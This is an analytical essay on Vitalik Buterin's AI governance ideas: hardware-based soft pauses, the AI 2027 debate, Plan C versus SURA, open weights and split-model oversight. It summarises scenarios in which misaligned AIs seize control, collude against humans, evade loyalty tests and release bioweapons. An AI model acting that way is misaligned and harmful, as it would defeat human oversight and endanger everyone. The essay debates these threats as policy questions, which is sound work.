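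The unanimity rule creates a different problem, since any one of the three bodies could stop most of the world's AI. A government might capture one and threaten to withhold its signature, or hackers might knock it offline for a week. A shutdown could disrupt hospitals and the AI that Buterin wants for finding flaws in software, if they depend on the same chips. If two signatures were enough, no single body could cause a shutdown, but two complacent bodies could keep the chips running through an emergency, so Buterin's version errs towards stopping. Giving each body this power fits poorly with a programme that tries to minimise central points of control, even though the bodies could only stop the machines, not use them.

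He concedes that liability and the pause "have holes in them" and are temporary stopgaps. He expects that whatever is possible on a supercomputer today will probably be possible on a laptop in five years, and the scheme doesn't restrict laptops. Five years may be too soon, because if the supercomputer has 100,000 chips, each as powerful as the laptop, efficiency would have to improve tenfold every year. But even slower progress would eventually make the pause ineffective.

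Buterin justifies such a short delay by arguing that a year in "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Scientists developed the COVID vaccines in under a year instead of the usual decade or so, which suggests a smaller factor, perhaps ten. Even a tenfold speedup would be a large gain, but it depends on people believing the warning.

### Later versions

By July 2025 Buterin seemed more committed to controls on hardware. In "My response to AI 2027", he wrote that the least intrusive and most robust way to slow risky AI was probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware. He insisted that militaries must not be exempt, because progress by militaries alone might increase the danger. He added that the secure hardware needed for defence would help inspectors verify a treaty. He has since said that the ability to pause would be more valuable than a ban on new data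 centres, which companies could easily get around.

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) republished the July essay with Kokotajlo's replies. One reader who joined the discussion, the political science student Noah Weinberger, doubted that a binding treaty was possible while China and the United States could each veto it in the UN Security Council. Under Buterin's signature system, one refusal would trigger the pause instead of blocking it, but the great powers would first have to agree to install the system.

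Some others are also interested in having this option. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) counts the ability to restrain AI development as one of three things needed to develop advanced AI safely, along with progress on safety and good evaluation of risk. The think tank RAND has advised the United States to invest in tracking computing power and in technology that could verify agreements, according to *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026). But RAND partly aims to secure an American advantage, which Buterin does not want.

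In his November 2026 essay, Buterin suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's parameters across jurisdictions, EconoTimes reports. This is similar in principle to the three signatures, because no single organisation could easily control the whole model.

### The argument over AI 2027

Buterin's July 2025 essay on AI 2027 was mainly about whether defence would be hopeless once superintelligence existed. AI 2027 is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published that April with the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In the ending where everyone dies, a fictional American company called OpenBrain races a Chinese rival and wrongly believes it has made its AI safe. An AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to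 kill the survivors. Kokotajlo says he and his co-authors did not expect progress to be quite that fast, and he regrets not saying so more often.

Buterin expects slower progress than AI 2027 describes, but he argues that the scenario fails even on its own timeline. In AI 2027, the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. Yet the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and people with those cures should be much harder to kill with a virus.

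He roughly estimates that better air might reduce transmission fourfold, prompt warnings to infected people threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold reduction, and he thinks a 10- to 20-fold reduction would stop even measles from spreading. Someone with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold reduction would be just about enough, but a tenfold one would not. The measures would also need very wide adoption, and an engineered virus could be worse than measles. But Buterin's argument doesn't require a complete defence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that had a high chance of partly failing.

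He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. The scenario includes 100 million superintelligent AI copies that think 2,400 times as fast as humans. If they can't produce secure code, he writes, people should doubt that superintelligence is as powerful as the scenario assumes. He wants people to defend themselves against persuasion with a loyal AI of their own, only slightly weaker than the persuader, that analyses what they are told. In an emergency it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and key programmers to have one.

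Kokotajlo replies that nobody could supply it. In his scenario, the leading companies absorb or crush their competitors during 2028, and the AIs that develop new technology all share the wrong goals. Those AIs could fund impressive defensive projects and neglect the ones that would stop them. He fears that defenders couldn't overcome even a six-month lead, and he expects that a company would fall more than three months behind if it took the time to make its AI trustworthy. He gives the example of France, which an unhackable power grid would not save from robot armies built in America and China.

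Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, thought it mattered more whether humans could learn to test an AI's loyalty in 2028 than whether they could build a loyal AI themselves. The AIs would have to keep people from discovering such a test. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that it would be harder for an AI only somewhat better than humans.

Kokotajlo also agreed with much of the essay. He expected a real conflict to be messier than the one in the scenario and accepted that longer timelines leave more room for defence. He shared Buterin's doubts about relying on one dominant AI and said he would prefer international governance. But he didn't think defence alone would be enough, since societies deal with murder by catching murderers, not by giving everyone body armour. He challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, predicting that it would be hard to explain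 who builds the protective AIs in time.

Other readers disagreed about how much a lead matters. Tom Davidson thought a defender six months behind might be fine, because both a takeover and the defences against it depend on physical infrastructure that takes years to build. Lukas Finnveden worried that several hostile AIs would cooperate against humans and divide the spoils. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, asked where he could find an AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and why nobody had built it beforehand. His example, from present technology, shows that defences can come late even when no hostile AI is sabotaging them.

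Buterin's argument makes extinction look less inevitable, but he writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else keeps up. Kokotajlo accepts that a trustworthy rival could deploy countermeasures quickly. They disagree mainly about whether such a rival would exist, and Buterin does not explain how to ensure that one would. A soft pause might help by slowing the leader while factories kept making filters and air testers.

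### Merging with machines

Defence alone would not keep humans from living as pets of much cleverer machines. Buterin's long-term answer is for humans to become part of the superintelligence, a path he describes as "far from original". At present, he wants developers to build AI as a tool and avoid highly autonomous agents. The next step is virtual reality, sensors that read electrical signals from muscles, and brain-computer interfaces, which would allow faster and richer feedback between people and AI. He imagines that superintelligence would eventually be "a tightly coupled combination of machines and us". He also hopes the interfaces will help people share thoughts in more detail.

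The path faces the same competitive pressure that he thinks would undo human command in *Star Trek*. If an AI thinks 2,400 times as fast as its human partner, waiting a minute for the human is equivalent to losing 40 hours of human thinking time. A faster connection speeds up communication but not human thought. Companies would have a strong reason to leave the human out, and they are already moving that way. Buterin noted in July 2025 that the length of tasks AI could do alone had recently been doubling about every seven months. A merger might survive this pressure if it also sped up human thought, or if governments restricted autonomous AI, which would again require enforcement.

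Brain interfaces would also create new ways to control people, since someone who hacks an implant might learn what its owner is thinking or interfere with those thoughts. The first people to enhance themselves could gain a large advantage over everyone else.

Time may be the greatest difficulty. Implants need surgery and long clinical trials, whereas the soft pause would last one or two years. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a global pause that would ideally last decades and give people time to make AI safe or to enhance human intelligence. A pause of that length seems more realistic for a merger. Buterin expects AI to speed up the research. Some simpler devices, such as wrist sensors and eye trackers, need no surgery and could make AI easier to direct fairly soon, but they would not make anyone think faster.

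## Who does he think should control advanced AI?

Buterin does not want any single company, government or international body to run the most capable AI. His followers seemed to agree in nine polls he ran in 2023, which asked them to choose between a monopoly on AI and a ten-year delay. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one.

Delay won all nine polls, but that result is less conclusive than it sounds, because the polls drew on overlapping audiences and people who follow a founder of Ethereum are unusually likely to distrust central authority. Changing the proposed monopolist made little difference, so these respondents seem to have objected to monopoly itself. They could choose only between delay and a monopoly, and had no option for several competing AI projects, which is roughly the current situation.

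Buterin argued from the results that licensing schemes limiting advanced AI to a few approved developers meet resistance because people don't want anyone to monopolise something so powerful. He wondered whether a ban on the most advanced research might be more popular if governments also required developers to open-source whatever remained legal.

### One project or many

In 2023 Buterin objected to the idea, supported by some people in AI safety, that governments should move the most advanced AI research into one international organisation and forbid it everywhere else. The organisation would have no rivals, so it could take as long as it needed. His practical objection was that people don't trust any particular institution with that much power. He also feared that the organisation could become the permanent tyranny he wants to avoid.

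Opponents of a single project often prefer what Buterin calls "polytheistic" AI, in which many groups build many AIs and none becomes far stronger than the others. Buterin has spent his career on decentralisation, but his experience with Ethereum made him doubt that this arrangement would last.

The computers that maintain Ethereum's shared record can run any of several programs, called clients, written by separate teams. The network treats a new entry as final once computers controlling two thirds of the money at stake agree on it. If one client runs on more than two thirds, a single bug in it could make the network finalise a false entry. A client called Prysm once had a share above 70%. Its share fell below 45% by late 2023, but only because people in the community noticed the danger and pressed operators to switch. Buterin stresses that the market did not correct the imbalance automatically.

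He expected a balance among superintelligent AIs to be even less stable. The strongest might improve itself and pull ahead quickly, and once AIs were more powerful than people, nobody could restore the balance. Even if the balance held, humans would be the pets of several AIs instead of one.

### The money

In 2021 the creators of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu sent Buterin about half of all its tokens without asking. The price then soared, and his holdings were worth billions of dollars on paper. He destroyed most of the tokens and asked people not to give him such power over their projects again, writing that he did not want to be "a locus of power of that kind".

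He gave half of the remainder to CryptoRelief, an Indian COVID fund that later passed some of the money to Balvi, and half to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He expected FLI to get $10 million to $25 million for its tokens, but by his account it raised about $500 million. FLI valued the gift at about $665 million in its accounts. The two figures may differ because it was hard to sell so many tokens without pushing the price down.

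His other gifts to AI safety were smaller and more deliberate. He gave MIRI about $764,000 in 2017 and ether worth about $4.4 million in 2021. He also has ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources. In 2021 he gave ether worth roughly $50 million to GiveWell, a charity evaluator that many effective altruists follow.

In March 2026 he publicly distanced himself from FLI. He said it had turned to political campaigning since his gift, and he feared that its approach would lead to "authoritarian and fragile" solutions. FLI had become known in 2023 for an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it organised a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe.

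Buterin's complaint has some merit. A ban that depends on a few governments can end when one of them changes its mind, and those governments would need intrusive powers to enforce it. But the hardware treaty and soft pause that he supports would also need governments to act, and governments seldom adopt such policies unless people campaign for them. AI companies and their investors also lobby, so if the safety movement stayed out of politics, it would leave the lobbying to them. His disagreement with FLI is therefore easier to defend if it concerns which laws to seek rather than whether to seek laws at all.

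The episode also fits his warnings about concentrated power. A single transfer made FLI one of the richest organisations in AI safety, and when he later disagreed with it, he could do nothing beyond saying so.

### The accelerationists

Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, both fear concentrated power. In their 2026 debate, they agreed that it would be dangerous for a small group to control AI, but they disagreed about whether people should steer technology. Buterin thinks people can and must choose its direction. Verdon's movement distrusts anyone who claims to know which technologies society should hold back, and it describes civilisation as a physical process that tends to capture more energy and grow more intelligent.

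Buterin and Verdon therefore agree less than they appear to. Verdon can treat a wide distribution of AI as nearly sufficient, because he expects competition to solve the remaining problems. Buterin thinks wide distribution is dangerous if the technology makes attack much easier than defence.

A few months earlier, in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025), Buterin had asked how easily people can use a style of argument to justify whatever they already wanted to do. One of his examples is the argument that superintelligence is inevitable, so people may as well speed it up. Many who argue this would profit from doing so. Inevitability also doesn't justify speeding it up, because a company that can bring superintelligence forward can choose not to, and the date matters if defences take years to build.

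Buterin also criticizes the plan to gather power now and do good with it later. He argues that until the decisive moment, a sincere altruist who follows this plan behaves exactly like someone who only wants power, so supporters learn too late which one they backed. He recommends holding some fixed rules that clever arguments can't easily overturn. He advised people worried about AI not to work for companies that speed up fully autonomous frontier AI, and not to live in the San Francisco Bay Area.

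Fixed rules sometimes give the wrong answer in unusual situations. A year later Scott Alexander, whom Buterin has admired since his teens, argued that the rule against working for AI companies was doing this.

### Alexander's case

In *Against SURA*, Alexander argues against a position he named "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his description of it in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. It holds that AI companies that take the risk seriously must stop even if they expect others to carry on, and that their worried employees, including those who work on safety, should quit. It also holds that a country that takes the risk seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects a rival such as China to keep racing.

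Alexander would most like a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, and he wants to preserve the chances of Plan C if it doesn't. In Plan C, the companies that care most about making AI safe build as large a lead as they can. When AI is about to become dangerous, they pause together, put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it just before less careful competitors catch up.

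Invented numbers can illustrate his worry about SURA. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a global pause, which humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving, and that without a pause Plan C would have a 50% chance of working. The overall chance of survival is 18% + 40% = 58%, with more than two thirds of it coming from Plan C. Now suppose a campaign for SURA raises the chance of a pause to 25%, but also leads careful people to leave the careful companies, which cuts Plan C's chance of working to 40%. The overall chance of survival falls to 22.5% + 30% = 52.5%, even though a pause has become more likely.

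The result reverses if Plan C was already nearly hopeless. If it had a 10% chance of working and the campaign cut that to 8%, survival would rise from 26% to 28.5%. Much of the disagreement about SURA is therefore about how likely a company in a hurry is to make superintelligence safe. Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a global pause probably won't happen, so much of humanity's chance of survival lies in Plan C. He isn't sure, but he expects reasonable versions of SURA to help even Plan C on balance. People who resign publicly also warn everyone else, which may make the remaining companies more careful.

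The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), he argues that careful companies need a lead because safety takes time and money. He says that if the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take bigger risks. He also thinks AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years. Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

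### "Basically the exact same thing"

Buterin replied on 28 November 2026, comparing Plan C to an American entrepreneur's post that he finds "openly domineering and jingoistic". He writes that Alexander's version is much more thoughtful, but that in practice the two are "basically the exact same thing". On his reading, the reasoning in both is that powerful AI is dangerous and "we" are the good guys, so we should build it first.

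Buterin bases his case on Alexander's own earlier writing. In an essay from the 2010s, Alexander praised reasoned debate as an "asymmetric weapon", one that works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin took the rule from essays like this that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted that way, and he thinks Plan C breaks it. A lead in AI helps whoever has it, and people at every lab can believe that theirs is the one that deserves it. He also suspects that in most human conflicts, both sides have good reason to think they are right.

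If several labs adopted Plan C, each might see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, according to EconoTimes' account of the essay. Labs that all claimed to be protecting the public would then be racing each other. The leading lab would also have reasons to become more secretive and trust fewer people. Buterin blames this way of thinking on what he says is a shift in the Bay Area's AI scene from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one.

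His argument holds even if every lab is sincere. Suppose two labs are equally careful, and either would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster if it built superintelligence without a rival. Each believes its own risk is 10% and the other's is 30%. Racing makes both hastier, which adds five percentage points to the risk. A lab that drops out expects a 30% risk, because its rival will carry on. A lab that stays in has an even chance of winning, so it expects the average of 10% and 30% plus the extra five points, which is 25%. Both therefore stay in, and the real risk rises from 20% to 25%.

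But if the figures of 10% and 30% are correct, the careful lab does reduce the risk by racing. Alexander can say that outsiders have evidence about which labs are better and don't have to trust a lab's opinion of itself. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique by a pseudonymous writer, attributes something close to Plan C to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. One point it lists in the strategy's favour is that Anthropic's models are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's. But good behaviour in today's models is only modest evidence about superintelligence, and little evidence of how a company would use a decisive advantage.

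CA23's most damaging objection is its forecast that, on current trends, Anthropic will have less than a month's lead to use for safety work. A company might test a model thoroughly in that time, but it could hardly do fundamental research on how to make superintelligence safe. Alexander hopes that several careful companies would pause together, but the length of their pause would still depend on the fastest company outside the agreement.

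### The argument over analogies

Alexander answered that Buterin had misdescribed him. In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says he favours bargains that benefit everyone, and that his first choice is a global pause and his second is a pause among the careful companies. If the bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't ask one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. He hates war, but wouldn't tell good people to desert the Ukrainian army.

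This is a good answer to the objection that Plan C would be terrible if everyone followed it. If every lab followed the rule "race only if the others refuse to stop", nobody would race. But each lab would have to judge whether the others had really refused, and a lab that wanted to continue could always find signs that they had.

The comparison with Ukraine is weaker because a careful lab that wins the race might still destroy the world by mistake, whereas a Ukrainian victory would not endanger everyone on Earth. Pace's own examples include this difference. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

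Most readers would arrest them. But Pace's government can stop both groups, and Alexander is asking what to do when nobody can. Another of Pace's examples avoids this problem because it is about an employee with no power over two rival companies. The employee's company works on AI safety while a competitor builds a doomsday device. Then the company starts building one too, arguing that its people are more upstanding and slightly better at safety, and the employee has to decide whether to stay.

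The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks AI labs have options other than stopping forever and racing. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026), he proposes that a leading lab publicly stop its work on more capable models and move staff to safety research and products. It would resume if other labs did not follow. Irving points out that companies are bad at acting on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' intentions, which they would have to do if they only promised to stop once everyone else does. Alexander might prefer that promise, which seems to require less sacrifice, but pausing first gives rivals something they can observe.

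Irving's plan addresses many of Alexander's fears, because the careful lab keeps its staff and can return to the race. The lab would still lose some of its lead, and if that lead is only a month, a pause long enough to influence anyone might use up all of it.

Buterin doesn't insist that everyone resign. EconoTimes reports that he presents SURA as one option for people who think their lab's work is too dangerous. They could also move to work that is entirely for social benefit, or leave quietly.

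### Open weights and China

Buterin thinks nobody should have a decisive lead in AI, and he sees a role for companies that release open-weight models in preventing one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes these from fully open-source models, whose developers also publish the training data and code. People can run and modify an open-weight model, but they can't fully check how its developer made it.

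Many of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese. In Lambert's timeline of important releases, the early entries come mainly from Meta and the French company Mistral, but all those from February to August 2026 come from the Chinese companies Zhipu and Moonshot AI. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, set off an argument in Washington. Fedasiuk (2026) writes in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that it compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle.

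The charge of freeriding is partly about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. American critics call Chinese labs that do this "distillation attackers", a label Buterin finds hard to take seriously. If distillation works well, it is also a problem for Plan C, because a company that sells access to its best model helps its competitors catch up. The company could keep the model secret, but it would then lose the income that pays for its lead.

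Buterin's sympathy for these labs comes partly from thinking about people outside the United States. If AI is as important as industrialisation, he writes, people will naturally object to a small group in one country deciding who will be a "second-class, first-class and business-class citizen". Plans to share the wealth from AI don't reassure him, because they might mainly benefit citizens of the country where a company operates and give most other people no legal claim, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). People who have already downloaded a model can keep it even if a government or company withdraws a promise to share.

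This is also the main argument against open weights. If a released model turns out to be good at designing viruses, its developer can't recall it, and users can train away its safeguards. The soft pause could limit how many copies run on industrial chips but wouldn't delete any. In fields where attack is easier than defence, open weights could produce the dangerous kind of decentralisation that d/acc is supposed to avoid. Mowshowitz's remark that some new AI abilities would be more frightening without a large American lead applies here.

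Open models currently lag behind closed ones, which offers some protection. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in December 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Defenders with access to the closed models can use that time to find and repair flaws before attackers everywhere have similar tools. But they depend on the leading companies for that access, and half a year is a short time for a hospital or power company to fix old software.

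Open weights also spread power less than the name suggests. Kimi K2, Moonshot's 2025 model, has about a trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they need about 500 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Most people will therefore rent access from somebody with a data centre. They can choose among many providers, but only a handful of companies train the models, and those companies could stop publishing them.

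### Do open weights answer his earlier doubts?

In 2023 Buterin thought a balance among many AIs would be unstable because the leader could pull away. Open-weight models counteract this by giving everyone a recent version of what the leader has. Whether this is enough depends on the speed of progress, and open weights help least in the sudden takeoff he fears most. A rival three months behind has about three quarters of the leader's capability if capability doubles every seven months, but only an eighth if it doubles every month.

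Open weights also do not solve the problem of humans becoming AI's pets, since people might have no more to do in a world full of freely available superintelligences than in a world with one. Buterin's position is more consistent if open weights are a policy for the period before superintelligence, with a ban or pause on anything far more capable. That is close to the combination he suggested in 2023. Deciding where to draw the line is hard because a model that is safe to release today may become dangerous when somebody finds a better way to use it.

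Buterin considers what he would do if he were more convinced that superintelligence was near and more opposed to open weights. His "transparent sandbox", which splits a model's parameters across jurisdictions, seems best suited to that case. In a simple version, computers in one country would hold the first half of a neural network and computers in another would hold the second half. The model would need both halves to produce each word or part of a word, so either country could stop the model. If a signal took a tenth of a second to go back and forth, producing a thousand words or parts of words would take at least 100 seconds, which would be tolerable for research but annoying in a chatbot.

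The split would remove the need to trust one lab's good intentions and, unlike open weights, would keep the model away from terrorists. It would fail if one host stole the other's half or if the two governments colluded. It also would not stop a competitor from building a complete model elsewhere, so it would need an agreement among the major powers, including the United States and China. Buterin wants more people overseeing superintelligence than Alexander does, but both would prefer that the leading powers first agree to slow down.
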